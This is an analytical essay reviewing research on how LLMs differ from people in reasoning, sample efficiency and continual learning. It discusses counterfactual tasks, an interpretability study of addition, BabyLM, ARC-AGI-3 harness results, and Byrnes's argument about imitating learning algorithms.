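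Models' performance depends on familiar content as well as familiar procedures. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports tests on two small models, with 7 and 3 billion weights, after reinforcement learning. When problems required reasoning from rules that contradicted known facts, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one. The paper concludes that models "consistently default to reciting memorized knowledge", which seems too strong given that both still answered roughly two in five of these problems correctly.

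*MemoReason* (2026) gave models the same task twice, once about familiar people or things and once about fictitious ones. The models did worse on the fictitious version. Earlier studies often used different texts for the two conditions, so one set might have been harder.

Outsiders can't see the training data of commercial models, so the effect of a task's rarity in that data is hard to test. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) estimates rarity from public code. It sets programming problems in five obscure languages, and Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public repositories as each of them. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely. But many obscure languages are designed to be awkward to use, so a model might fail for reasons other than rarity. Comparing rot-12 with rot-13 is less realistic, but it isolates the effect of rarity better.

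### Puzzles with a reordered alphabet

Letter-string puzzles, unlike the cipher tests, have been used to compare models with people. In one puzzle, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the task is to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter moved one place along the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or surpassed college students on many problems of this kind.

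In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and three GPT models the same analogy puzzles with a reordered alphabet, printed with the question. For example, if "b" and "u" swap places, replacing the last letter of "q r s t" with the next letter in the alphabet gives "q r s b". The rule is as simple as before, but a memorised alphabet gives the wrong answer. Some versions used an invented alphabet of symbols. People did about as well on the altered puzzles as on the ordinary ones, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. The models could generally say which letter came next in the new alphabet, so they had understood the basic instruction.

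Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that the altered puzzles also test whether a model can keep track of positions in an unfamiliar list. LLMs were known to be poor at counting. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs solved the puzzles about as well as people did. On this account, when the model failed the puzzles, it had found the analogy but lost track of the positions.

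The reply makes a convincing case that models can see the pattern, since the program only looks up letters and the model has to decide what to look up, though models still differ from people, who did the bookkeeping themselves. A test of whether a model can form an analogy should include the tool, but anyone predicting whether success on familiar puzzles will carry over to unfamiliar ones should also look at the scores without it.

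Both sides used models that are now several generations old. Later models can count positions in their written reasoning, much as GPT-4 did with a program. Given o1's results on rare tasks, reordering the alphabet should reduce their accuracy much less, but any remaining effect would be hard to see on puzzles they solve almost perfectly.

### How a model adds two numbers

Accuracy tests can only suggest how a model reaches an answer, while interpretability research examines the calculations inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, made of units that respond to recognisable patterns, and traced which units influenced which. They checked the result by suppressing or activating the corresponding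 patterns in the original model and observing what changed.

They found two parallel routes. One estimates the sum, combining "a number near 36" with "a number near 60" to get roughly 92. The other handles the last digit and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Neither route is enough by itself, but together they can determine the answer. If the first narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

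When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Training texts contain many explanations of addition like this one, but they don't contain the method the network developed, because nobody had written it down. The model had learned to add and to explain addition from different evidence, and the training objective never required its explanation to match its method. People's accounts of their own thinking can also be wrong, so the mismatch alone doesn't set models apart from people.

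The answer was right, and the model had not memorised it. The same last-digit units were active in different texts, for example when the model had to predict the year of a journal article from the volume number. In this respect, the unfamiliar method is more general than a list of sums. But it is not enough for 3,648 + 5,971, because a rough size and a last digit don't determine the middle digits. For that sum, a model needs other methods as well or has to write out the steps.

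The readable substitute captures only part of what the network does, and Lindsey and colleagues found that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The addition result therefore shows that a model can reach a right answer in a way that schools don't teach, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Predicting what people do

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared models with people across many tasks at once in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a dataset from hundreds of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each record is a transcript of one person's session, including the instructions, what the person saw and what they answered. The researchers measured the probability that a model gave to each answer the person chose. This is the pretraining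 loss applied to human choices, so it measures how well a model predicts the choices, not whether it reaches them in the same way as people do.

In almost every comparison between a base model and its post-trained version, across three families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo), the base model predicted people better. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. Both effects are small by the usual conventions, but they were consistent across families and sizes.

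In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people. The early stage of training therefore still makes models more human-like in this sense, but the later stages now undo more of that gain.

The gap was widest on reasoning and language tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's rules of thumb and biases from text, and that reasoning training replaces them with correct answers. If so, part of the measured loss is an improvement for anyone who wants right answers. Whether post-training makes a model worse at predicting people depends on what it rewards. Centaur, a model that researchers fine-tuned on an earlier collection of such experiments, predicted people better than before even on tasks outside its training data, by 0.28 standard deviations.

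Models can also match human readers poorly because they predict the next word too well. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews studies of reading times. People read predictable words faster, so a model that predicts the same words as people do should explain where readers slow down. Until about 2022, models that predicted the next word better also explained reading times better, but with more powerful models the relationship reversed.

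Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to memory. A model predicts "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers don't know or have forgotten where he was born. A model can also retrieve an exact word from thousands of words earlier, whereas a reader's memory of the text fades. Sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be the verb, are very hard for readers but cause models very little difficulty, possibly because a model can keep several interpretations open at once. Models with less training data or restricted access to earlier words tend to match readers better, which supports this explanation.

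This is compatible with the finding that newer base models are better at predicting people, because Binz and colleagues measured choices in experiments, while Oh and Linzen discuss how long people spend on each word. A model could become more like people by the first measure and less like them by the second, so a general statement that models are or aren't human-like means little unless it specifies the measure.

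### Whether people learn by prediction too

If people learned only from feedback and LLMs only from prediction, we might expect the two kinds of learning to leave clearly different traces. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in 102 adults who spent seven days learning a small artificial language. The learners judged whether sentences were grammatical and were told after each judgment whether they were right. The researchers scanned the learners' brains on the first day.

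They also trained tiny networks of the same design on the language, each with a different objective. One learned to predict the next token, another learned from labels whether sentences were grammatical, and a third learned the same judgement from rewards. For pairs of sentences, the researchers compared how much the brain's responses differed with how much the network's internal states differed. If the two sets of differences match, the network and the brain group the sentences in a similar way.

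The predicting network matched the brain data best, even though the people were learning from feedback. The reward-trained network reached an average accuracy of 96%, compared with the learners' 79% on the last day, but it showed no significant similarity to their brain activity.

Feedback mattered more for explaining differences between learners. Early answers alone predicted learners' scores on new sentences on the seventh day with a correlation of 0.27. Adding the brain activity that best matched the label-trained network raised the correlation to 0.43, while adding the activity that matched the predicting network didn't reliably improve the prediction. The difference between the two was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the label-trained network's match with the brain varied a good deal between training runs.

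The study used two-layer networks and an invented language, so its results do not directly apply to how a large model does mathematics or writes code. The objectives also required different training inputs, which may explain some of the differences. Yang and colleagues do not conclude that human learning depends on prediction, but their result counts against a sharp contrast between machines that predict and people who learn from correction, since people may well be predicting while they are being corrected.

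### Different, worse and fragile

The evidence supports three separate findings, none of which implies the others, though critics often treat any departure from human behaviour as a weakness. A model is different if it reaches its answers differently from people or makes different mistakes. It is worse if it performs less well than people on the same task. It is fragile if its performance drops after a change that leaves the task equally difficult, such as a new shift in a cipher.

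Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews several comparisons between people and models. In one, both rated how natural sentences sounded. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, which is about as high as one could ask. When a picture came before the sentence, the models' ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, while people's hardly changed. People's ratings do move towards the middle when a passage of text comes first.

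In another comparison, people and five models wrote stories for a sequence of film images. The best models scored slightly lower than people on a combined measure of coherence that the researchers had designed themselves. The human stories averaged 0.50 and the best models 0.45, or 0.48 and 0.46 with a longer prompt. The human stories were also less predictable word by word. Lappin takes this as support for the view that the human stories are more original, though a text can be surprising without being original.

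Models can also appear worse than people because the test was unequal. Researchers reported in 2022 that several models did worse than chance on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", where the verb "holds" has to agree with "man". People do better, but the people in such experiments had received instructions and the models had not. When Lampinen (2024) put two examples in the prompt, a model with 7 billion weights did at least as well as people, and one with 70 billion did better on almost all the sentence types.

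Lappin concludes that LLMs rely mainly on pattern recognition and reason significantly worse on kinds of problem they weren't trained on. The evidence he cites is weaker for current models than this conclusion suggests. BERT, a language model from 2018, shows the clearest decline. Another model, RoBERTa, lost only about 2 percentage points when researchers tested it on a different branch of computer science. In the planning experiments, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did badly as the problems grew, but nobody gave the same problems to people.

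To show that a model is more fragile than people, researchers have to test both on the familiar and altered versions of a task. Lewis and Mitchell did this with their alphabets, but McCoy and colleagues did not do it with their ciphers. A later model may also lose the fragility without becoming more like a person. Reasoning training nearly closed o1's gap between common and rare tasks, but in the models Binz and colleagues compared, the same general kind of training made the models' predictions of human behaviour less accurate.

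## How people learn a new task and how much less data they need

A model can match a person at a task but need far more experience to learn it. Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of data or practice. Researchers can measure it over everything the learner has taken in since birth or the start of training, or over only the practice a new task takes, given what the learner already knows. LLMs look far less efficient than people by the first measure, but recent models do much better by the second.

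### What a person brings to a new task

A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours of practice, an example Ilya Sutskever discusses in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*. She has most of what she needs before the first lesson. She wants to reach the end of the road without hitting anything, and her years as a passenger and pedestrian have taught her what a red light means and what cyclists tend to do. If she isn't sure how sharply the brakes work, she can press them gently in an empty car park and feel the car's response at once.

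She also senses how well she is driving long before an examiner tells her. Sutskever compares this to a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever suspects that evolution built part of the human value function into our emotions. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. This is a single case retold from memory, but it suggests that solving puzzles and making sensible choices are separate abilities.

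Pretraining supplies quick feedback, because the loss scores every token. But the model doesn't choose what to look at next. Developers set the order of the text, regardless of what the model has learned so far.

Young children can learn how a new device works by choosing what to try. In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik describe experiments with a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when the right blocks, called "blickets", are placed on it. Sometimes the machine needs only one blicket, and sometimes a combination. Even four-year-olds found out which blocks were blickets by trying them, and then used them to start the machine.

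Earlier experience makes this kind of search much shorter. If there are six blocks and one blicket is enough to activate the machine, testing each block alone identifies all the blickets in six trials. If the machine needs two at once, those six trials don't identify any blickets, and there are 15 pairs to try. A child who has already seen a machine that needs pairs can start with pairs on the next one. Psychologists use the term "over-hypothesis" for this knowledge of what kind of rule to expect.

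The researchers also described the children's trials in words to several language models of the time and asked which blocks were blickets. The models did poorly. They hadn't chosen the trials, so this tested their ability to draw conclusions from evidence, not to gather it.

### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, argue that LLMs are a cultural technology, like writing or libraries. They hold that LLMs are very good at passing on what people already know, but that discovering something new takes contact with the world. To test imitation and innovation separately, they asked two questions about the same set of objects, such as a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. The imitation question was which object goes best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. The innovation question was which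 object could be used to draw a circle without a compass, and the answer was the teapot.

The participants were 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five models. Each model answered every question six times, once for each possible order of the options. The percentages of expected answers were:

| | Imitation | Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
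| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Guessing would give 33%. Text-davinci-003 scored 8.9%, so far below chance that it must have strongly favored a wrong answer, and the researchers report that models tended to pick the ruler. One would expect this of a system that relies on which words occur together.

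GPT-4 fits the argument less well. It scored clearly below the adults on innovation, by about 20 points, but its 9-point gap to the children is less than twice the standard error. The score on the innovation question rose from 9% for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, released in November 2022, to 76% for GPT-4, released in March 2023. If learning from text and images prevented a model from finding new uses for objects, we wouldn't expect the score to rise so fast. The paper's title also allows for such progress by including "(Yet)" after what models cannot do.

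The comparison was not quite equal either. The children watched animations of each scene while the models had only text, although Yiu and colleagues mention ongoing work in which children managed with text alone. Picking a teapot out of three objects is also much easier than thinking of one.

### Counting words and counting bytes

A child hears roughly 100 million words by early adolescence. At three quarters of a word per token, DeepSeek's 33 trillion pretraining tokens come to about 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times as many. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller ratio of about 1,000 to 10,000 times, which corresponds to models trained on 100 billion to a trillion words.

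LeCun counts bytes instead, and estimates that all public text holds about as much data as a child sees in four years. If a child is awake for 16,000 hours in that time and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the total is about 115 trillion bytes. At three or four bytes per token, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens come to between 99 and 132 trillion bytes. By this count, the child is no more data-efficient than the model, and older children have taken in more data than the model has.

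The two counts disagree because the word count leaves out everything a child learns by looking, touching and moving about, while the byte count includes a great deal of signal that the child learns nothing from. A child who stares at a blank wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes at LeCun's rate, more than twenty times the size of Shakespeare's complete works. Those works contain far more worth learning per byte, because people wrote them to tell other people things.

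Which count is more relevant depends on the skill. Years of seeing roads obviously matter for learning to drive. Vision can't be essential for language and abstract reasoning, because children born blind also learn to talk and reason, although they still hear, touch and act. So the byte count doesn't resolve the puzzle about language.

The word count is also misleading because the model and the child don't learn the same things. DeepSeek's training text covers far more subjects than any thirteen-year-old has studied, so the ratio of 250,000 exaggerates how much more text a model needs for any one of them. A fairer comparison would train a model on as many words as a child encounters and test it only on what a child learns from them.

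### Language models on a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge has run such a test since 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in the smaller track. About 28% of the text that the organisers supply is speech to children, and the rest is mostly children's stories, film subtitles, simplified encyclopedia articles and conversation (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Much of the scoring compares the probabilities that a model gives to two texts. For example, a model should give "the dogs bark" a higher probability than "the dogs barks".

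Models can learn a lot of grammar from small amounts of text. Warstadt and colleagues report that, on the challenge's tests, the winning entries of the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many of the best entries trained models to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides as well as to predict the next token, so each sentence provided more training. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the 2025 winner in the smaller track adapted its choice of hidden words during training.

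Models have one advantage over children here. They may go through their text up to ten times, so they can read as many as a billion words. The organisers set this limit after the 2024 round, in which entries that used more computing power tended to do better. They thought hundreds of repetitions were an implausible model of how children learn.

Making training more like a childhood has helped less than one might expect. Some entrants had their model interact with a second model acting as a caregiver, but none of these did better than the models in the main track. No entry that trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baseline models. There were few entries of either kind, so these results are weak evidence about what pictures and conversation do for children.

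Gul and colleagues also report that in-context learning is hard to achieve in models of this size. A model can thus learn a good deal of grammar from 100 million words and still be unable to learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Children who have heard a similar number of words can do this. LLMs may need the enormous amount of text in ordinary pretraining to acquire that ability.

### Sutskever on why people generalise better

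Sutskever's explanation is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they learn less from each experience when they face something new. He compares two imaginary students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first student.

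The example is persuasive partly because it selects for talent. Someone who does well after 100 hours must have had unusual ability, whereas the other student may or may not have had it. A high score after long practice is therefore weak evidence of what else a programmer can do, which is also Chollet's objection to measuring intelligence by skill. This is a reason to distrust scores on heavily practised tasks, but it doesn't show that long practice makes a programmer narrow or that models generalise badly.

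Patel suggested childhood and evolution as human counterparts to pretraining. Sutskever sees some similarity to both but doesn't think either matches. A fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it "much more deeply" and doesn't make the mistakes models make. Evolution comes closer for vision, hearing and movement, because our ancestors needed these for hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever says a five-year-old who has seen little more than their parents' home can already recognise cars well enough to drive.

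Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, yet people learn them quickly and reliably. Sutskever concludes that people "might have just better machine learning, period". He says he has ideas about the missing principle but can't discuss them. He also says neurons may do more computing than we think, which would make matching people harder.

The size of the genome supports part of his argument. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each hold roughly 750 million bytes, far too little for anything like the data used in pretraining. Evolution could have supplied a good way of learning and some useful starting assumptions, but hardly a body of knowledge. It is less clear that people have a better general learning method. They may learn algebra with the help of much older abilities for space, quantity and language, and a teenager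 who starts to program already has about fifteen years of other experience.

### Scott Alexander on levels

Scott Alexander's February 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, relies on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. If this theory is right, people learn by prediction too, and "just a next-token predictor" describes how a model learned rather than how it thinks.

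He distinguishes several levels in both brains and language models. Evolution produced the brain's learning methods, much as AI companies produced those of language models. Those methods, mainly prediction, shaped the neurons or the weights. The result is a model of the world, which depends on low-level machinery that nobody would have guessed. A child may learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about prediction or reproduction.

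His example from inside an LLM comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how Claude decides where a line of text should break. This is literally a next-token prediction task. The network does it by tracking its position in the line as a point on a helix in six dimensions and comparing that position with the line's length by a kind of rotation, rather than by looking up which token usually follows another.

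Alexander is right that the training objective doesn't tell us what a trained network does inside, and the two routes that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition are another example. His claim about brains is less certain. Predictive coding is influential, but neuroscientists still dispute how much of the brain's learning it explains, and he calls the analogy to LLMs very close but not exact. The seven-day language study, in which a predicting network matched the learners' brain activity best, gives his claim about brains modest support. One difference between people and LLMs is that what a person senses next depends on what she does, so she also learns what her actions lead to by predicting it, whereas nothing a model does in pretraining affects the next token in the text.

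Alexander's essay answers people who deny that models really think, and Sutskever isn't one of them. Two learners can both learn by prediction and still need very different amounts of data, so Alexander's argument about levels and Sutskever's about efficiency could both be right. Alexander also expects people and models to differ in ways that follow from what each had to predict.

### Learning from video and action

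LeCun also thinks that learners should predict, but he proposes that they predict summaries of data instead of tokens. The Harvard slides that contain his error formula also present this alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA for video hides part of a clip from the model. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. Another network then predicts the embedding of the hidden part. Because the loss compares embeddings instead of pixels, the model can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. If the encoder gave every clip the same embedding, the predictions would always be correct but useless, so the training has to prevent this.

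To act, the system needs another network that predicts how a given movement will change the embedding. People give it a goal in the form of a picture. The system compares many sequences of movements, finds the one whose predicted result is closest to the picture, makes the first movement in that sequence, then plans again. It has an explicit goal and can predict the results of its movements before making them, both of which are missing from pretraining on text.

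Meta tested this with V-JEPA 2 in 2025. The model learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and then from less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. It could then control arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It picked up an object and put it elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. For these tasks, people had to provide pictures of the intermediate steps, and the results were sensitive to the camera's position.

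After watching a million hours of video, V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of practice to learn a new skill, which supports LeCun's view that learning to predict video is good preparation for action. But a million hours is about sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and a four-year-old can do far more with a cup than move it. So learning from sensory data isn't enough by itself to make a model learn as efficiently as a child. Children also act on what they see from the beginning, while V-JEPA 2 only watched until the last 62 hours of its training.

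### Learning an unfamiliar game

Comparing how efficiently people and models learn requires tasks that are new to both, which Chollet's ARC-AGI series aims to provide. In the first version, from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, larger pretraining runs hardly improved scores, which rose only when models began to reason at length before answering. The second version, from 2025, has harder rules that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds.

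The Foundation suspects that developers have since trained their models on many similar puzzles, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 received only numbers, with no explanation of which colour each number stood for. It still referred to "green" and "magenta" cells in its reasoning, and these colours matched the code that ARC uses.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what each key does, which objects matter, what counts as winning and how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. A player who presses keys at random should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

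The Foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed on first contact. "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that everyone did.

The score measures how few actions a model needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, it scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, excluding those who gave up, so an average person scores well below 100%. OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

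In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The test stops a model after five times the baseline number of actions, so every completed level earns at least 4%. The model therefore completed at most about an eighth of the levels, counting later ones more heavily, and the squaring alone doesn't explain its low score. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively.

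By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under the same kind of minimal conditions, and 99.9% with OpenAI's method of managing the model's context, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In one run with OpenAI's method, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that models would still need more exploration than people even when they won, and acknowledges that this was wrong.

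Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. It wrote down rules, positions and plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position and whether the player is carrying anything. Working this way is much closer to forming a theory of the game and acting on it than to trying moves until one works.

### What the two scores measure

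The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the software that manages a model's memory and moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew long. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

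Memory explains only part of Astra's result, though. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. With similar memory settings, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than those on which Astra scored 99.9%.

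The lower figure is better for comparing models with each other, because every model plays under the same conditions. The higher figure seems to me a fairer comparison with people than it might first appear, since human testers also remembered what they had just been thinking.

The adapter also contains no hints about the games, unlike harnesses that people build for particular games, which can raise scores without improving learning. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

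Both figures show that a model can work out an unfamiliar game while its weights stay fixed, and the higher one shows it can do so in fewer moves than most people. This is strong evidence against the claim that LLMs always need far more practice than people on a new task. It is much weaker evidence about how much total experience the skill required. Outsiders don't know how many similar games OpenAI's models played in training, and ARC Prize can keep its test games private but can't stop developers from generating similar ones. By Chollet's definition, such practice would count against the model.

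The efficiency is also measured in moves, not money. The run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Without its notes, Astra would have to work out each game again in a new session.

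## Whether models can go on learning after training

Continual learning means acquiring lasting new knowledge and skills after training, with each addition building on earlier ones. A person who has played twenty unfamiliar games has gained more than the equivalent of twenty sets of notes like Astra's, because playing them has probably also changed how she approaches the next game. Researchers disagree about whether a model with fixed weights can learn continually by keeping good notes.

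### Keeping information and gaining knowledge

Developers can give a model new information without retraining it. They can put it in the prompt, which holds one to two million tokens in several models, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. They can also store it in a database that software searches for relevant passages (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), or have the model write notes for later sessions. Transformer compares a model that relies on these aids to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

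Notes capture some things a worker learns much better than others. In her first week, a new editor finds out that the director hates semicolons, and one line in a file would pass this on. After two years, she can tell from a first draft which argument a particular client will reject. She could fill a notebook with advice about this and still leave her successor much worse at it.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutskever, argued in June 2025 that models can't replace workers while they lack this ability to improve on the job. Transformer reports that he called this a "huge huge problem" and didn't expect a solution within the next few years. It was also his first reason for expecting AGI later than many people at the leading laboratories do, according to the online essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, which argues that a solution may be closer than most people assume. Patel's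 argument is stronger for jobs in which people keep improving for years than for jobs that a newcomer can do well from written instructions. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI disagrees with Patel and thinks larger systems will produce something "indistinguishable" from human learning without any special method.

Developers can keep training a model's weights, but the same weights serve many tasks, so a change that improves performance on new material can ruin performance on old material. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old material into the new reduces it but means training on more material. Developers also have reasons to keep the weights fixed. If a model learned from every conversation, users could teach it to be racist, and safety tests apply only to the weights that testers examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn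 During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual practice, in which a company collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it and then releases it.

The disagreement is partly about what "continual learning" means. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, counts abilities that accumulate in the harness as well as in the weights. By that definition, Astra's notes qualify if they last and later notes build on them.

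### Byrnes's argument about imitation

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, defines continual learning more narrowly. His examples are AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself, the deep Q-network, which learned Atari games by trial and error, and the human brain. Each has a way of choosing the next action and a rule for permanently changing its weights. Such a learner gains new ways of understanding its world, can build on them to go from random weights to expert skill, and discovers things that nobody has shown it. He adds that no set of notes could replace the twenty years a 15-year-old would need to become a world expert.

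Byrnes's argument starts with a thought experiment in which a transformer, the type of network that nearly all LLMs use, is trained to predict the moves of a deep Q-network as it learns the Atari game Breakout. The Q-network starts with random weights and improves over a million steps. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by making whichever move it assigns the highest probability. The Q-network would go on improving if left running. Byrnes thinks the transformer would not keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played in ways it had never seen, even if all those moves fitted into its context.

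The Q-network improves because a program keeps changing its weights, with each change building on the last. The transformer's weights no longer change, so it has only its activations, the temporary values it computes from its context. To keep matching the Q-network, it would have to use those activations to work out what the Q-network's weights would have become by now. Byrnes holds that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm becomes after millions of steps is to run it for millions of steps. Anyone who does that is running the learning algorithm instead of imitating it.

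He grants that an ideal imitator could do better. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computable program and would need unlimited computing power, would eventually find the Q-network's own learning algorithm. Training a transformer, by contrast, searches only among possible weights for that transformer. He thinks an LLM can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics. But for the same reason, he thinks it can't imitate the learning that changed Joe, at least not well enough to continue it for years in a field that doesn't yet exist.

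Frozen weights, by definition, don't change, and few would dispute that AlphaZero learns by changing its weights. The argument therefore depends on the claim that activations can't stand in for millions of weight updates, which is a judgement about what is practical rather than a proof. One reader of the post trained a small network to imitate a simple rule for choosing between slot machines, using records of 50 steps, and the network kept learning successfully until step 100. This shows that a network can copy a learning rule, but that rule needs little more than a running count of wins for each machine, so a network may still be unable to copy one with millions of weights.

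Byrnes tells readers not to conclude that LLMs can't reach superintelligence. He also sets aside the question of how much imitation contributes to today's models, now that developers also train them with reinforcement learning. He expects someone to eventually invent real continual learning, in the form of a program that changes weights.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

In the discussion of his post, Byrnes claims more broadly that no prompt or notebook can replace learning in the weights. He imagines an LLM whose training data contain no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it. He predicts that the model would fail if it were given linear algebra textbooks in its context and asked hard questions that the books don't answer directly.

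A linear algebra textbook is hard for a model to learn from in context because its concepts depend on each other. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses. A reader who doesn't know what a matrix is, or how to multiply a vector by one, can't understand that definition. A transformer processes its context in a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below have computed. If it took 20 layers to process matrices, 20 more for multiplication and another 20 for eigenvectors, a 60-layer network would have none left to answer a question about them. The weights don't change before the next token, so the textbook is no easier to understand then.

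A student with the same books would be lost at first too. But her brain changes as she studies, and after some weeks she can read the sentence about eigenvectors and use it to understand the next one. Byrnes thinks her notebook matters much less than this change. Even if she had the finished notebook on the first day, she would still have weeks of learning to do.

Nobody has run the experiment. He offers indirect evidence: companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, some people doing very original work report that LLMs revert to familiar concepts, and models struggle with large private programs that resemble nothing on the internet. This evidence fits his theory but also fits others. Companies would want more data even if models learned well from their prompts, and a large private program may simply contain more than the model can keep track of. The ARC-AGI-3 games give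 some evidence against his theory, since Astra worked out their unfamiliar rules with fixed weights. However, those rules rest on simple ideas about objects and movement, whereas linear algebra has many new concepts that build on each other.

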